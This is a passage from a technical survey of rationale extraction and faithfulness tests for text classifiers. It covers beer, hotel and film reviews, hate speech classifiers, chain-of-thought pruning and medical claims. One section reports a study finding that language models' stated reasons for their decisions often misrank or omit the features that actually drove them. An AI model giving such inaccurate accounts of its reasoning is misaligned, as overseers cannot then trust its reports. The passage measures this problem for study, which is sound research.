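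This should make the selector's search easier. Under MMI, a selector that has chosen the bottle size can lower its loss by moving to either taste or smell, and it may get stuck on taste. Liu and colleagues argue that a penalty for spurious words prevents the move to taste only at the right weight. If the weight is too small, taste still has a lower loss than the bottle size, and if it is too large, the penalty outweighs the difference between the bottle size and the smell.

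The training resembles MCD's, with the remainder in place of the rationale:

$$\text{predictor: }\min\; H_c(Y,f_P(X))+H_c(Y,f_P(X_{-R}))$$

$$\text{selector: }\min\; -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_P(X)\,\Vert\,f_P(X_{-R})\big)+\Omega(Z)$$

The complement predictor of 2019 also penalised leaving informative words unselected, but it kept the usual loss on the rationale. MRD drops that loss, so its predictor never trains on the selected words, and Liu and colleagues report no classification accuracy. To get a classifier that provably ignores the unselected words, one would have to train another predictor on the rationales afterwards.

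The table applies four criteria to the example. The first three columns are averages over all reviews, in bits. The CPNS column is the geometric mean of the drops in label probability for a review in which both sentences are favourable and the rating is good.

| Selection | MMI (higher is better) | MCD (lower is better) | MRD (higher is better) | CPNS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle size | 0 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
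| Taste | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Smell | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Smell and bottle size | 0.53 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Smell and taste | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |

Before the selector has found the smell sentence, MRD is the only criterion that scores taste no higher than the bottle size. Afterwards, however, it is the only one that favours adding taste, because the taste sentence is then the best evidence about the rating left in the remainder, and removing it raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53. MRD therefore risks selecting spurious words whenever the rationale can be longer than the text that states the real causes.

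Only CPNS ranks the smell sentence alone above every other selection. MMI and MCD rely on the length penalty to remove the superfluous sentence. However, CPNS gives the taste sentence alone a score of 0.26, so it does not steer a selector away from taste before the selector has found the smell sentence.

### When the assumptions fail

The MCD theorem requires that the label does not influence the text. Its developers argue that this holds for most datasets because people collect the texts before annotating them. They give a counterexample in which images of digits are coloured according to their labels. BeerAdvocate is a less obvious exception, since drinkers may write their overall verdict to match their ratings.

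In the example from *Invariant Rationalization*, the smell sentence influences the rating and the rating influences the overall sentence. Each sentence has 0.53 bits of information about the rating, and together they have 0.74. Keeping only the smell sentence leaves 0.21 bits unexplained, so MCD favours selecting both. If there is room for only one, MCD scores them equally, because keeping either leaves 0.21 bits unexplained. MRD also scores them equally, because removing either loses 0.21 bits. CPNS gives them equal scores too.

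The proof also assumes that the text contains every direct cause of the label. Suppose the rating follows the actual smell of the beer, and the smell sentence describes that smell correctly only 90 per cent of the time. Given a favourable smell sentence, the probability of a good rating is now 0.88 if the taste sentence is favourable and 0.63 if it is not, because the taste sentence helps indicate whether the smell sentence is accurate. MCD then favours selecting both sentences, and MRD no longer scores taste like noise. The CPNS score for taste alongside smell rises from 0 to 0.06 when both are favourable. This case is probably common, because a short remark such as "nice aroma" leaves out much of what the drinker smelled.

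Redundant evidence affects the criteria differently. If "smells wonderful" and "a lovely aroma" are each enough for the label, selecting either phrase or both satisfies MCD. CPNS is 1 for one phrase and 0 for the pair. MRD is 0 for one phrase, because removing it changes nothing, and high only when both are removed. This makes MRD suitable for finding all the evidence, and it should help recall against annotators who mark whole sentences. But if a selector has found neither phrase, choosing one doesn't raise its score, so the simpler search that Liu and colleagues describe is not guaranteed when a review states its reasons twice.

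The redundant phrase may also be spurious. If the taste sentence were favourable exactly when the smell sentence was, each alone would satisfy MCD, and none of the four criteria could identify the cause.

### Results on unfiltered beer reviews

Both groups of experiments used GRUs and the unfiltered beer reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative training reviews and texts of up to 256 tokens. The table gives rationale F1, and the MCD and MRD figures are averages over five seeds. The first column contains the RNP figures that the MCD paper copied from Yue and colleagues, and the second contains the figures that Liu and colleagues reported a year later.

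| Aspect and share selected | RNP, copied | RNP, later | FR | MCD | MRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10% | 23.6 | 60.0 | 52.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Appearance, 20% | 42.0 | 73.5 | 79.6 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Appearance, 30% | 30.5 | 70.3 | 62.3 | 73.4 | 73.5 |
| Smell, 10% | 37.6 | 43.5 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 68.1 |
| Smell, 20% | 43.5 | 67.7 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| Smell, 30% | 36.4 | 53.9 | 49.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
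| Palate, 10% | 24.0 | 52.4 | 42.3 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| Palate, 20% | 27.8 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Palate, 30% | 22.6 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 42.9 | 43.0 |

MCD's headline gain is 13.7 points over FR, on smell at 10 per cent. Its average lead over RNP is 30.8 points with the copied figures but 7.0 with the later ones. Even the 7.0 average is raised by a 22-point lead on smell at 10 per cent, where RNP's standard deviation was 21.7, so some RNP runs must have gone badly wrong. MCD still beats RNP in all nine rows, but most of the apparent improvement came from a weak baseline.

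Replacing the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant, changed MCD's F1 by between −6.6 and +4.9 points.

On the beer reviews, MRD's largest lead over MCD is 10.4 points, for palate at 10 per cent. Its lead is 3.6 points or less in every other row, and less than a point at 30 per cent. The shrinking lead fits the calculation that MRD starts to favour spurious words when the rationale is longer than necessary, since annotators marked only 12 to 19 per cent of each beer review. On the hotel reviews, however, the lead grows from 0.7–1.7 points at 10 per cent to 3.3–4.7 points at 30 per cent. Aspects are less correlated in the hotel reviews, which may be why longer rationales do less harm there.

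MCD also worked unusually well with pretrained models. On filtered appearance reviews, when the methods selected about as many words as people had marked, MCD reached an F1 of 87.1 with BERT, compared with 29.8 for FR and 14.7 for RNP. With GRUs, FR scored slightly higher than MCD, at 82.8 against 80.1. The researchers warn that results with pretrained models are very sensitive to tuning, and they recommend testing new ideas on small models until someone understands why.

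### Measuring which words the network uses

*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different weakness of MMI. Suppose two phrases of praise each predict a good rating with probability 0.9 and give independent evidence. The first lowers the cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.11, but adding the second lowers it only a little further, to 0.01, so training does little to make the selector find the rest of the rationale.

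They confirmed this with a trained RNP predictor by replacing some of the words that people had marked with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60 per cent of the words were marked ones, adding more marked words changed the loss much less.

Their alternative uses the norm, or length, of $\mathrm{Enc}(R)$, the vector that the predictor's encoder produces from the selected words. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights. In trained networks, these matrices tend to have low rank, so they respond to only some input directions. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a matrix of four rows and three columns, whose first row contains only ones and whose last row contains only zeros. The input $(1,0,0,0)$ selects the first row and gives $(1,1,1)$, which has norm $\sqrt3$, while $(0,0,0,1)$ selects the last row and gives only zeros. Features that the network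 has learned to use should likewise produce a larger norm than unfamiliar ones. In the replacement experiment, the norm kept growing, and grew faster, as the share of genuine words rose.

The method, N2R (norm to rationale), therefore selects the words that produce the largest norm:

$$\text{selector: }\min\; -\log\lVert\mathrm{Enc}(R)\rVert_2+\Omega(Z)\qquad\text{predictor: }\min\; H_c(Y,f_P(R))$$

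A second phrase that doubles the norm lowers the selector's loss by 0.69, compared with 0.09 for cross-entropy in the example above, so this rule favours including redundant evidence.

The label does not appear in the selector's loss and affects the selection only through what the predictor has learned. If the predictor relies on praise for the colour when it predicts the smell rating, that praise will produce a large norm. N2R can thus identify words that the network uses, but it does not distinguish causes from spurious features. It cannot be added to the table of four criteria because the norm depends on the trained weights and not just on the probabilities.

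Liu and colleagues used GRUs, selected about 15 per cent of the words and averaged their results over five random seeds. They also tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They either fine-tuned it on the sentiment labels or gave it two reviews with their rationales as examples.

| F1 | Beer appearance | Beer smell | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
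| A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| N2R | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| N2R combined with MMI | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 60.2 | 59.8 | 53.3 | 39.9 |
| Llama, two examples | 15.7 | 20.6 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

N2R clearly outperforms A2I, Liu and colleagues' attacker method, on appearance and cleanliness, but its lead on smell is within the noise. The paper reports gains as relative percentages, so the 8.3 per cent gain for appearance is 5.6 points. The 5.1 per cent gain it reports for hotel service is based on the combined method's score of 49.5, whereas N2R alone gained 3.2 per cent.

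Llama's best result is ahead of N2R on both hotel datasets but far behind on both beer datasets. With two examples, its F1 for appearance was about the same as for random selection. In one appearance review, it quoted praise for the aftertaste and the carbonation. However, Liu and colleagues did not control how many words Llama selected. After fine-tuning, it had higher precision than N2R on all four datasets but lower recall, so a longer selection might have scored better. They also tested only this one small model from 2024, so we can infer little about larger ones.

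The most relevant test for spurious features used about 11,700 photographs of birds, which the model had to classify as waterbirds or landbirds. In the example Liu and colleagues show, RNP selects a small part of the bird and much of the water, while N2R selects the whole bird. Across the dataset, N2R raised F1 from 35.0 to 49.1 and accuracy from 81.3 to 86.5 per cent. RNP was the only competing rationale method, so the test does not show how N2R compares with methods designed to remove spurious features.

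### Which figures are comparable

The MCD and MRD results on unfiltered beer reviews can be compared with each other but not with N2R's beer results, because N2R's number of training reviews matches the filtered corpus. All three methods used the same hotel data, but N2R selected 15 per cent of the words, while MRD's results are for 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Each method's gain over its own RNP baseline is therefore a safer guide than its raw score. For service, N2R gained 1.8 points, while MRD gained 3.2 at 10 per cent and 3.6 at 20 per cent. For cleanliness, N2R gained 4.2 points, while MRD gained 1.0 at 10 per cent and 1.6 at 20 per cent.

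Comparisons with the CPNS penalty need more caution. Using BERT and selecting about 10 per cent of the words, MRD had an F1 of 54.6 for appearance and 55.1 for smell, and N2R had 49.9 and 57.6. Both papers compare these scores with the published 39.0 and 49.1 for the CPNS penalty with the continuity term. The newer papers list 936 annotated reviews for appearance and 877 for smell, with texts of up to 256 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested on 200 shorter reviews per aspect. If the newer BERT tests used the larger sets, the scores come from different reviews. MRD's appearance score also has a standard deviation of 8.8. The size of the lead is therefore uncertain, though differences in the data seem unlikely to explain all of the 10 to 16 points for appearance.

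### The effect of a single word

Selecting a rationale does not show how much any word in it matters. Frees and Pollack (2025) estimate the average effect of one word across a whole dataset in *CausalSent Interpretable Sentiment Classification with RieszNet*. IMDB film reviews that contain "love" are 18.4 percentage points more likely to have a positive label. They estimate that the word itself raises the chance by only 2.9 points, and that much of the rest comes from correlation with other parts of the text.

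Let $W$ be 1 if a review contains the word, let $V$ be the rest of the review, and let $g$ be the classifier's probability of a positive label. The estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\Big[g(V_i,1)-g(V_i,0)+\hat\alpha(V_i,W_i)\big(Y_i-g(V_i,W_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms are the change in the prediction when the program adds or masks the word. The last term corrects for the classifier's errors, giving most weight to reviews where the word's presence or absence is surprising given the rest of the text. The usual method of weighting divides by the word's probability, so a review containing a word with a probability of 0.001 would get a weight of 1,000. To avoid such extreme values, a second output of the network learns the weights directly.

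To check the method, Frees and Pollack put the word "artichoke" at the start of some reviews and changed labels to create known effects of 25 or 50 points in either direction. The version of the method they then used for "love" had average errors of 5 to 13 points. These errors all exceed the 2.9-point effect they report, so the estimate is hard to distinguish from zero, even though repeated runs stayed between 2.3 and 3.4. The checks do support the weaker conclusion that the effect is well below 18.4 points.

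Frees and Pollack acknowledge that film reviews violate a central assumption of the method, that similar texts exist with and without the word. The average effect also combines very different uses of a word. "Love" can praise the film, describe the plot or belong to a title such as "Love Actually". The word could therefore still decide the label of a particular review even if its average effect is small.

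## Testing explanations by removing and keeping words

We can test whether "love" decides the label of a particular film review by deleting the word, running the classifier again and comparing the two predictions. This doesn't require access to the classifier's internal numbers, so it works on any classifier, including one that reads the whole text and selects no rationale. The words to test can come from a selector, a post hoc method that scores every word, or the reasons a language model states for its prediction.

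### The ERASER scores

*ERASER* defines two scores for such tests. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label after reading the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale and $x\setminus r$ the text without it. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)\qquad\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

Suppose a classifier gives the label "good smell" a probability of 0.90 for a full ale review, 0.35 if we delete the phrase about caramel, and 0.80 if we keep only that phrase. The phrase has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.10. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score is better, because the score measures how much the probability falls when we delete the rest of the text.

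Comprehensiveness deletes the whole rationale at once, as the MRD criterion does, while CPNS drops one token at a time. A rationale with both "smells wonderful" and "a lovely aroma" can therefore have high comprehensiveness even though each phrase has a CPNS of 0. Neither ERASER score measures efficiency. Adding "the" to a good rationale is not penalised, and the full text would usually score best, so the scores are only comparable between rationales of similar length.

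For methods that rank words, the benchmark deletes or keeps the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averages the results. The table shows three methods and a random ranking for the same film-review classifier. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. Attention weights are numbers in the network that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. The last column measures agreement with human annotations, where 1 is perfect.

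| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random ranking | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME has the best faithfulness scores, but the words it selects agree with the annotators' choices only slightly more than random words do. Attention weights score poorly on faithfulness but agree well with the annotators. LIME has an advantage on the faithfulness tests because, like them, it works by altering the text and recording the output.

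Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS) measures the effect of adding a feature to a text that lacks both the feature and the label, whereas the ERASER score measures the effect of deleting everything except the feature from a text that has both. The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose a classifier labels every text positive unless it contains a complaint, and gives the positive label a probability of 0.90 for a favourable review and 0.88 for an empty text. Keeping only the word "the" from the review lowers that probability by about 0.02, which is a nearly perfect ERASER score. But the PS of "the" is close to zero, because adding it to a page of complaints does not make the prediction positive.

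### Replacing words instead of deleting them

A text with words removed is unlike the texts the classifier was trained on, so its output may change because the input is unfamiliar rather than because the removed words mattered. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that explanations from such texts partly reflect the model's random initialisation and prior, although people expect them to reflect what the model learned from the data. They propose including texts with missing words in the training, but concede that this may not remove the problem entirely. Select-then-predict models are less affected because their predictors are trained on fragments from the start.

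In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) replace words with plausible alternatives without changing the classifier. To measure how necessary "women" is for labelling the post "I hate women" as hateful, a program masks the word, sometimes together with others, and a language model fills each gap with one to seven tokens, producing texts such as "I hate crying" and "I hate surprises". Necessity is the share of these texts that the classifier no longer labels hateful. To measure sufficiency, the program keeps "women", replaces other words and counts how often the label stays the same.

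The program tests each word in about 100 altered texts, and usually uses each text to test several words. A text with $k$ of its $n$ words replaced has a weight of $1/k$ in the necessity of each replaced word and $1/(n-k)$ in the sufficiency of each remaining one. A changed label therefore adds most to a word's necessity when only that word was replaced, and an unchanged label adds most to its sufficiency when only that word was kept.

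BERT correctly predicts a masked word about half the time, so it would often put a predictable word back and make that word seem unimportant. Balkır and colleagues instead use a version of GPT-2 that they trained to fill gaps using only posts labelled neutral. A model trained on all posts might surround "women" with a new hateful remark. The classifier would correctly flag the remark, but the score would attribute the result to "women". With neutral replacements, the sufficiency score is close to Pearl's because it measures what happens when the word appears in a harmless text.

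### False alarms in hate speech classifiers

Balkır and colleagues trained six BERT classifiers on three collections of posts, labelled either for hate speech or for abusive language in general. They measured necessity and sufficiency on openly hateful sentences about women or Muslims from HateCheck, a suite of handwritten test cases. For one classifier, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much", but only 0.20 in the same sentence about Muslims. "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1.00 in that sentence, compared with 0.30 for "women" in the original, so the classifier's prediction for the sentence about Muslims depended little on "disgust".

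If a group's name is enough for the classifier to label a sentence hateful, the classifier should also flag harmless sentences about that group. The table compares each name's average sufficiency in hateful sentences with the share of neutral or friendly sentences that the classifier flagged.

| Training data and label | "Women", sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged, per cent | "Muslims", sufficiency | Harmless sentences flagged, per cent |
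|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2 | 0.81 | 78 |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2 | 0.82 | 78 |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2 | 0.74 | 78 |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31 | 0.41 | 22 |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36 | 0.88 | 82 |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42 | 0.88 | 96 |

Sorting the twelve pairs by sufficiency also sorts them by error rate, with one exception. This is good evidence for the score, because the harmless sentences were not used to calculate it. The exact percentages may be unreliable, since three different classifiers have identical error rates for both groups.

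SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the words, gave "Muslims" almost the same importance in the two abuse classifiers, 0.39 in the one trained on the Founta data and 0.37 in the one trained on the Davidson data. But the Founta classifier wrongly flagged 78 per cent of the harmless sentences about Muslims, compared with 22 per cent for the Davidson classifier. The word's sufficiency scores, 0.82 for Founta and 0.41 for Davidson, reflected this difference.

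The results for necessity are less clear. A classifier that does not depend on the group's name should also flag abuse of other targets. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest average necessity and flagged 37 per cent of insults to objects such as cauliflower, while the Vidgen hate classifier had the highest and flagged none. The pattern is weaker for the classifiers in between. The Davidson hate classifier had a necessity of 0.58 for "women" but flagged only 2 per cent of insults to objects. Insults to individuals are a poor test for the half of the classifiers trained to detect abuse, since these should flag "You make me sick".

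### Reasons that language models give for their decisions

The same tests apply to explanations that language models generate for their own answers. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. They count each GPT-5.4 level as a separate model, so GPT-5.4 makes up half of the eight models in every average.

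In one task, the models matched each of 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisors. Eighteen fields, such as age and financial goals, described each client. In the other task, the models rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity or an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules. After each decision, the model chose from a fixed list the three features that had influenced it most and ranked them. The instructions specified what kind of reason to give by telling the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a feature were different, and whether the feature alone would determine the outcome.

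Pawar and colleagues tested necessity by changing one client field to the most different valid value, or deleting one risky passage, and counting how often the decision changed in three runs. They tested sufficiency by marking the other 17 fields as unknown, or deleting the other risky passages, and counting how often the decision stayed the same. Any change in the risk rating, even by one point, counted as a changed decision.

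Changing the field that a model named first led to a different advisor in 73 per cent of runs, compared with 58 per cent for the field it named second and 48 per cent for the third. Far fewer of the named fields were sufficient on their own. When the model was given only one of the three, it chose the same advisor in about 26 per cent of runs, which is not surprising, since a good match rarely depends on one fact about a client. In the risk task, deleting the passage named third changed the rating 22 per cent of the time, and keeping it as the only risky passage reproduced the rating 4 per cent of the time.

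The table shows how well the order of the three reasons matched their scores, and how often a feature the model did not name scored higher than the lowest-scoring one it named.

| Average over eight models | Advisors | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Order against necessity, correlation | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Order against sufficiency, correlation | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Stronger feature left out, necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
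| Stronger feature left out, sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

With three reasons and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 for a perfect order, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped, and 0 on average for a random order. The stated order therefore contains some information but is often wrong. Models also differed widely. In the risk task, the correlation with necessity was 0.711 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.014 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

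The figures for omitted features make the models look worse than they are. In the advisor task, the test compares the best of 15 unnamed fields with the worst of three named ones, and each score comes from only three runs. It is fairer to compare averages over several fields. The three named fields had a mean necessity of 0.584, while the three strongest unnamed fields, picked afterwards for their high scores, averaged 0.561, so the models must have chosen better than at random. In the risk task, few prompts had more than one risky passage left to omit, so the lower rates don't show that the explanations were better.

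More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its reasons. It left out a field with a higher sufficiency in 76 per cent of advisor decisions without reasoning, and in 40 per cent at the highest reasoning setting. The order of its reasons did not improve as steadily.

All these scores depend on the replacement text. In a check with two Claude models, Pawar and colleagues swapped the passage named first for one from a different risk category, and the rating changed in 71 per cent of runs. When the replacement came from the same category, the rating still changed in 31 per cent, and the figure was about the same for the passages named second and third. Since the kind of risk had not changed, much of that 31 per cent probably comes from sensitivity to wording. So a low necessity score, such as the 22 per cent above, may not mean that the named risk mattered at all.

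### Scoring the steps of a chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score each step by its probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). Let $S=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ be a chain of steps for a question with the correct answer $y$. To test step $t$, they replace it with an alternative $\bar s_t$ and have a model write new later steps $s'_{>t}$. With $A_S$ for the answer that follows from the chain $S$,

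$$\mathrm{PNS}=P\big(A_S=y,\;A_{S'}\neq y\big),\qquad S'=(s_{<t},\,\bar s_t,\,s'_{>t})$$

When we delete a step from a chain of reasoning, the later steps must change because they depend on the earlier ones. When CPNS drops "caramel" from a selection, the other words can stay as they are. Suppose a chain for $99^2+99+1$ contains the steps "$99^2=9801$" and "$9801+99=9900$". If we deleted only the first step, 9801 would still appear in the second, and the first would seem unnecessary.

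Estimating the score is easier than for words. If the original chain always leads to the correct answer, the PNS is simply the probability that the altered chain does not, and no assumption of monotonicity is needed. The program therefore generates $k$ continuations, and a second model $V$ judges whether each is valid:

$$\mathrm{PNS}\approx 1-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}V\big(S'^{(i)}\big)$$

A step scores 0.1 if nine of ten continuations succeed without it, and 0.8 if two do. The method removes steps that score below a threshold. In practice, it treats a chain as always correct if it leads to the right answer once. If the original chain succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the altered one fails 70 per cent of the time, the PNS can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, but the method gives 0.7.

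The score also depends on the model that writes the new steps. A strong model may reach the answer by another route, making the removed step look unnecessary even though a weaker model may fail without it. Yu and colleagues require the new steps to differ in meaning from the old ones, so that the model cannot just restore the removed step. The score measures whether a step helps to reach the correct answer, whereas the ERASER scores measure whether words support the model's own prediction, even if that prediction is wrong.

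On GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems, removing low-scoring steps shortened the chains of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct from an average of 114 tokens to 27 and raised accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent. But the procedure uses the correct answers, so this does not mean the model would do better on new problems. As a fairer test, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 1,229 chains, either full or pruned. The table gives their accuracy and average length on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

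| Accuracy, per cent / tokens | Before | Full chains | Pruned chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.4 / 1,442 | 81.6 / 1,457 | 78.2 / 912 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 84.6 / 1,325 | 82.8 / 1,446 | 91.7 / 1,041 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 85.8 / 1,744 | 59.8 / 2,043 | 86.7 / 1,031 |

Pruned chains made all three models briefer without lowering their accuracy, though the first model learned more from the full chains. The comparison does not include chains shortened to the same length by another rule, so part of the effect may come from the examples being shorter, regardless of which steps they leave out.

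### Finding shortcuts and checking that a classifier uses them

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the choice of which words to test for classifiers, which someone previously had to make. It also keeps the correct label fixed during the test, so a changed prediction is a mistake rather than a reasonable response to a different text.

1. The language model GPT-4o reads unlabelled training texts and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text.
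2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
3. A further test keeps the patterns that seem to mislead the classifier. It looks for texts that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The one-line program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
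5. A pattern counts as a verified shortcut if the edits lower the predicted probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

On MNLI, a large corpus for natural language inference, 625 proposals yielded ten patterns. The method verified nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining. The largest effect was in pairs of sentences that shared more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the classifier's probability for "the first implies the second" by 15 points. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 8 points. Researchers already knew of both shortcuts, so finding them again is evidence that the method works.

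The pattern with the strongest statistical association failed the test for both models. It consists of a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this example is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed for BERT. The pattern failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, too few for a reliable result.

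The list of patterns can also help repair a classifier. On CivilComments, a corpus of online comments labelled as toxic or not, Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on groups of comments balanced for nine patterns. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and identity (such as Muslim or Black) rose from 59.0 to 71.8 per cent. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1 per cent with hand-labelled groups.

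### Dependence on words and good reasons

Most of the patterns in the toxic comments mention race, religion or sexual orientation, and a classifier should not treat such mentions as toxic. But the largest effect came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. The method counts these insults as a shortcut, although an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic.

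The edits were supposed to leave the comment toxic, so the insult cannot have been necessary for the correct label. It may still have been a good reason for the label if the comment contained another one, just as "smells wonderful" is a good reason even when "a lovely aroma" also appears. The large drop suggests that the classifier relies too heavily on a few familiar insults, but the editor often removed several patterns at once, so part of the drop may have other causes. A human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments kept their label, but only five of those edits concerned insults.

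Film reviews gave the opposite result. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" were strongly associated with the label, but removing them changed BERT's predictions by less than one point on average, and none qualified as a shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that models have learned to ignore such correlations. A simpler explanation is that an edit that preserves the sentiment has to express the same praise or complaint in other words, which the classifier handles equally well. If so, the classifier may well depend on the praise a review expresses, even though it doesn't depend on those particular words.

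In both cases, the test measured how much the classifier depended on the words, and people had to judge whether that dependence was justified. The same is true of hate speech. A high necessity for "women" in "I hate women" is correct, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but a high sufficiency for the same word is a fault. People cannot tell this from the two scores alone. They also need a view of what hate speech is, which Balkır and colleagues took from HateCheck's labels. Hase and colleagues likewise warn that explanations of this kind do not show that a decision is right.

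## Tests on medical records

When the text is a medical record, judging whether a classifier relies on good reasons requires a clinician, whose time is expensive. Zhang and colleagues designed the causal penalty with medical records in mind, but they could not afford expert annotations for their own medical data. Other researchers have collected such annotations, though mostly to test different kinds of model.

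### Predicting an eye disease from insurance claims

Geographic atrophy is an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration in which patches of the retina die. Zhang and colleagues used American insurance claims to try to identify patients at high risk of it. Their private dataset covers 329,023 patients diagnosed from 2018 to 2021 and 991,946 others with at least one risk factor. They took each patient's most recent two years of visits, kept the patients with 100 to 150 entries, and drew 10,000 with the disease and 30,000 without. They used half of these patients for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing.

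Each input was a sequence of about 122 codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, such as the code for low back pain. The networks had the same architecture as in the tests on reviews, but they learned a new list of numbers for each code because BERT's vocabulary consists of ordinary words. The selector kept 5 per cent of the codes, or about six per patient.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over five seeds. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

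| Method | AUC, per cent | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal penalty | 84.3 | 0.2 |
| FR | 84.2 | 1.0 |
| VIB | 84.0 | 0.5 |
| RNP | 83.3 | 0.8 |

The causal method's lead over RNP is 2.7 times its standard error, but its leads over VIB and FR could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues call the differences in prediction negligible and argue that, when accuracy is comparable, interpretability matters more in healthcare. The case for the causal penalty therefore depends on the quality of its rationales.

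The evidence that the causal method selects relevant codes is an illustrated example. In it, the method selected codes for a visual field defect, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and type 1 diabetes with nerve damage, which the researchers describe as strong risk factors. They consider many of the other methods' selections irrelevant, such as RNP's choice of low back pain. But VIB also selected visual field defects, atrial fibrillation and type 1 diabetes, and the causal method also selected hip pain and erectile dysfunction. The researchers do not say how they chose the example from the 10,000 test patients, and no clinician rated the selections without knowing which method had made them.

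The experiment shows that a selector with the causal penalty can learn from coded records and predict as well as its competitors. It provides almost no evidence that the selected codes are better. The researchers could have tested this without annotators by planting an irrelevant code in the records, as they did with punctuation in the beer reviews.

### Risk factors and causes

A code can be a risk factor for a disease without being a cause of it. Suppose that age affects both the heart and the retina, but atrial fibrillation does not affect the eyes. In the older half of the patients, 40 per cent have atrial fibrillation and 30 per cent have geographic atrophy. In the younger half, both figures are 10 per cent, and within each half the two conditions are unrelated. Geographic atrophy then occurs in 26 per cent of patients with atrial fibrillation, compared with 20 per cent of all patients.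 If the selector keeps only the code for atrial fibrillation, dropping it lowers the predicted probability from 0.26 to 0.20, so the code gets a causal score of 0.06. The score would fall to zero if the selector also kept a code that revealed the patient's age, but diagnosis codes rarely reveal age.

The illustration is harder to interpret because the researchers only included patients without the disease if they had at least one risk factor. Having a risk factor is therefore not enough to distinguish the two groups, so the model has to use which factors a patient has, how many, or something else in the claims.

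Another problem is that the code for the visual field defect could predict the recorded diagnosis without having any connection to the cause of geographic atrophy. The claims describe the defect as homonymous, meaning that it affects the same side of vision in both eyes. Such a defect usually results from damage to the brain, for example after a stroke, rather than the retina. However, it may lead to an eye examination, during which a doctor can discover the atrophy. Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether the two years of visits ended before the diagnosis. If they did not, some codes could be consequences of the diagnosis.

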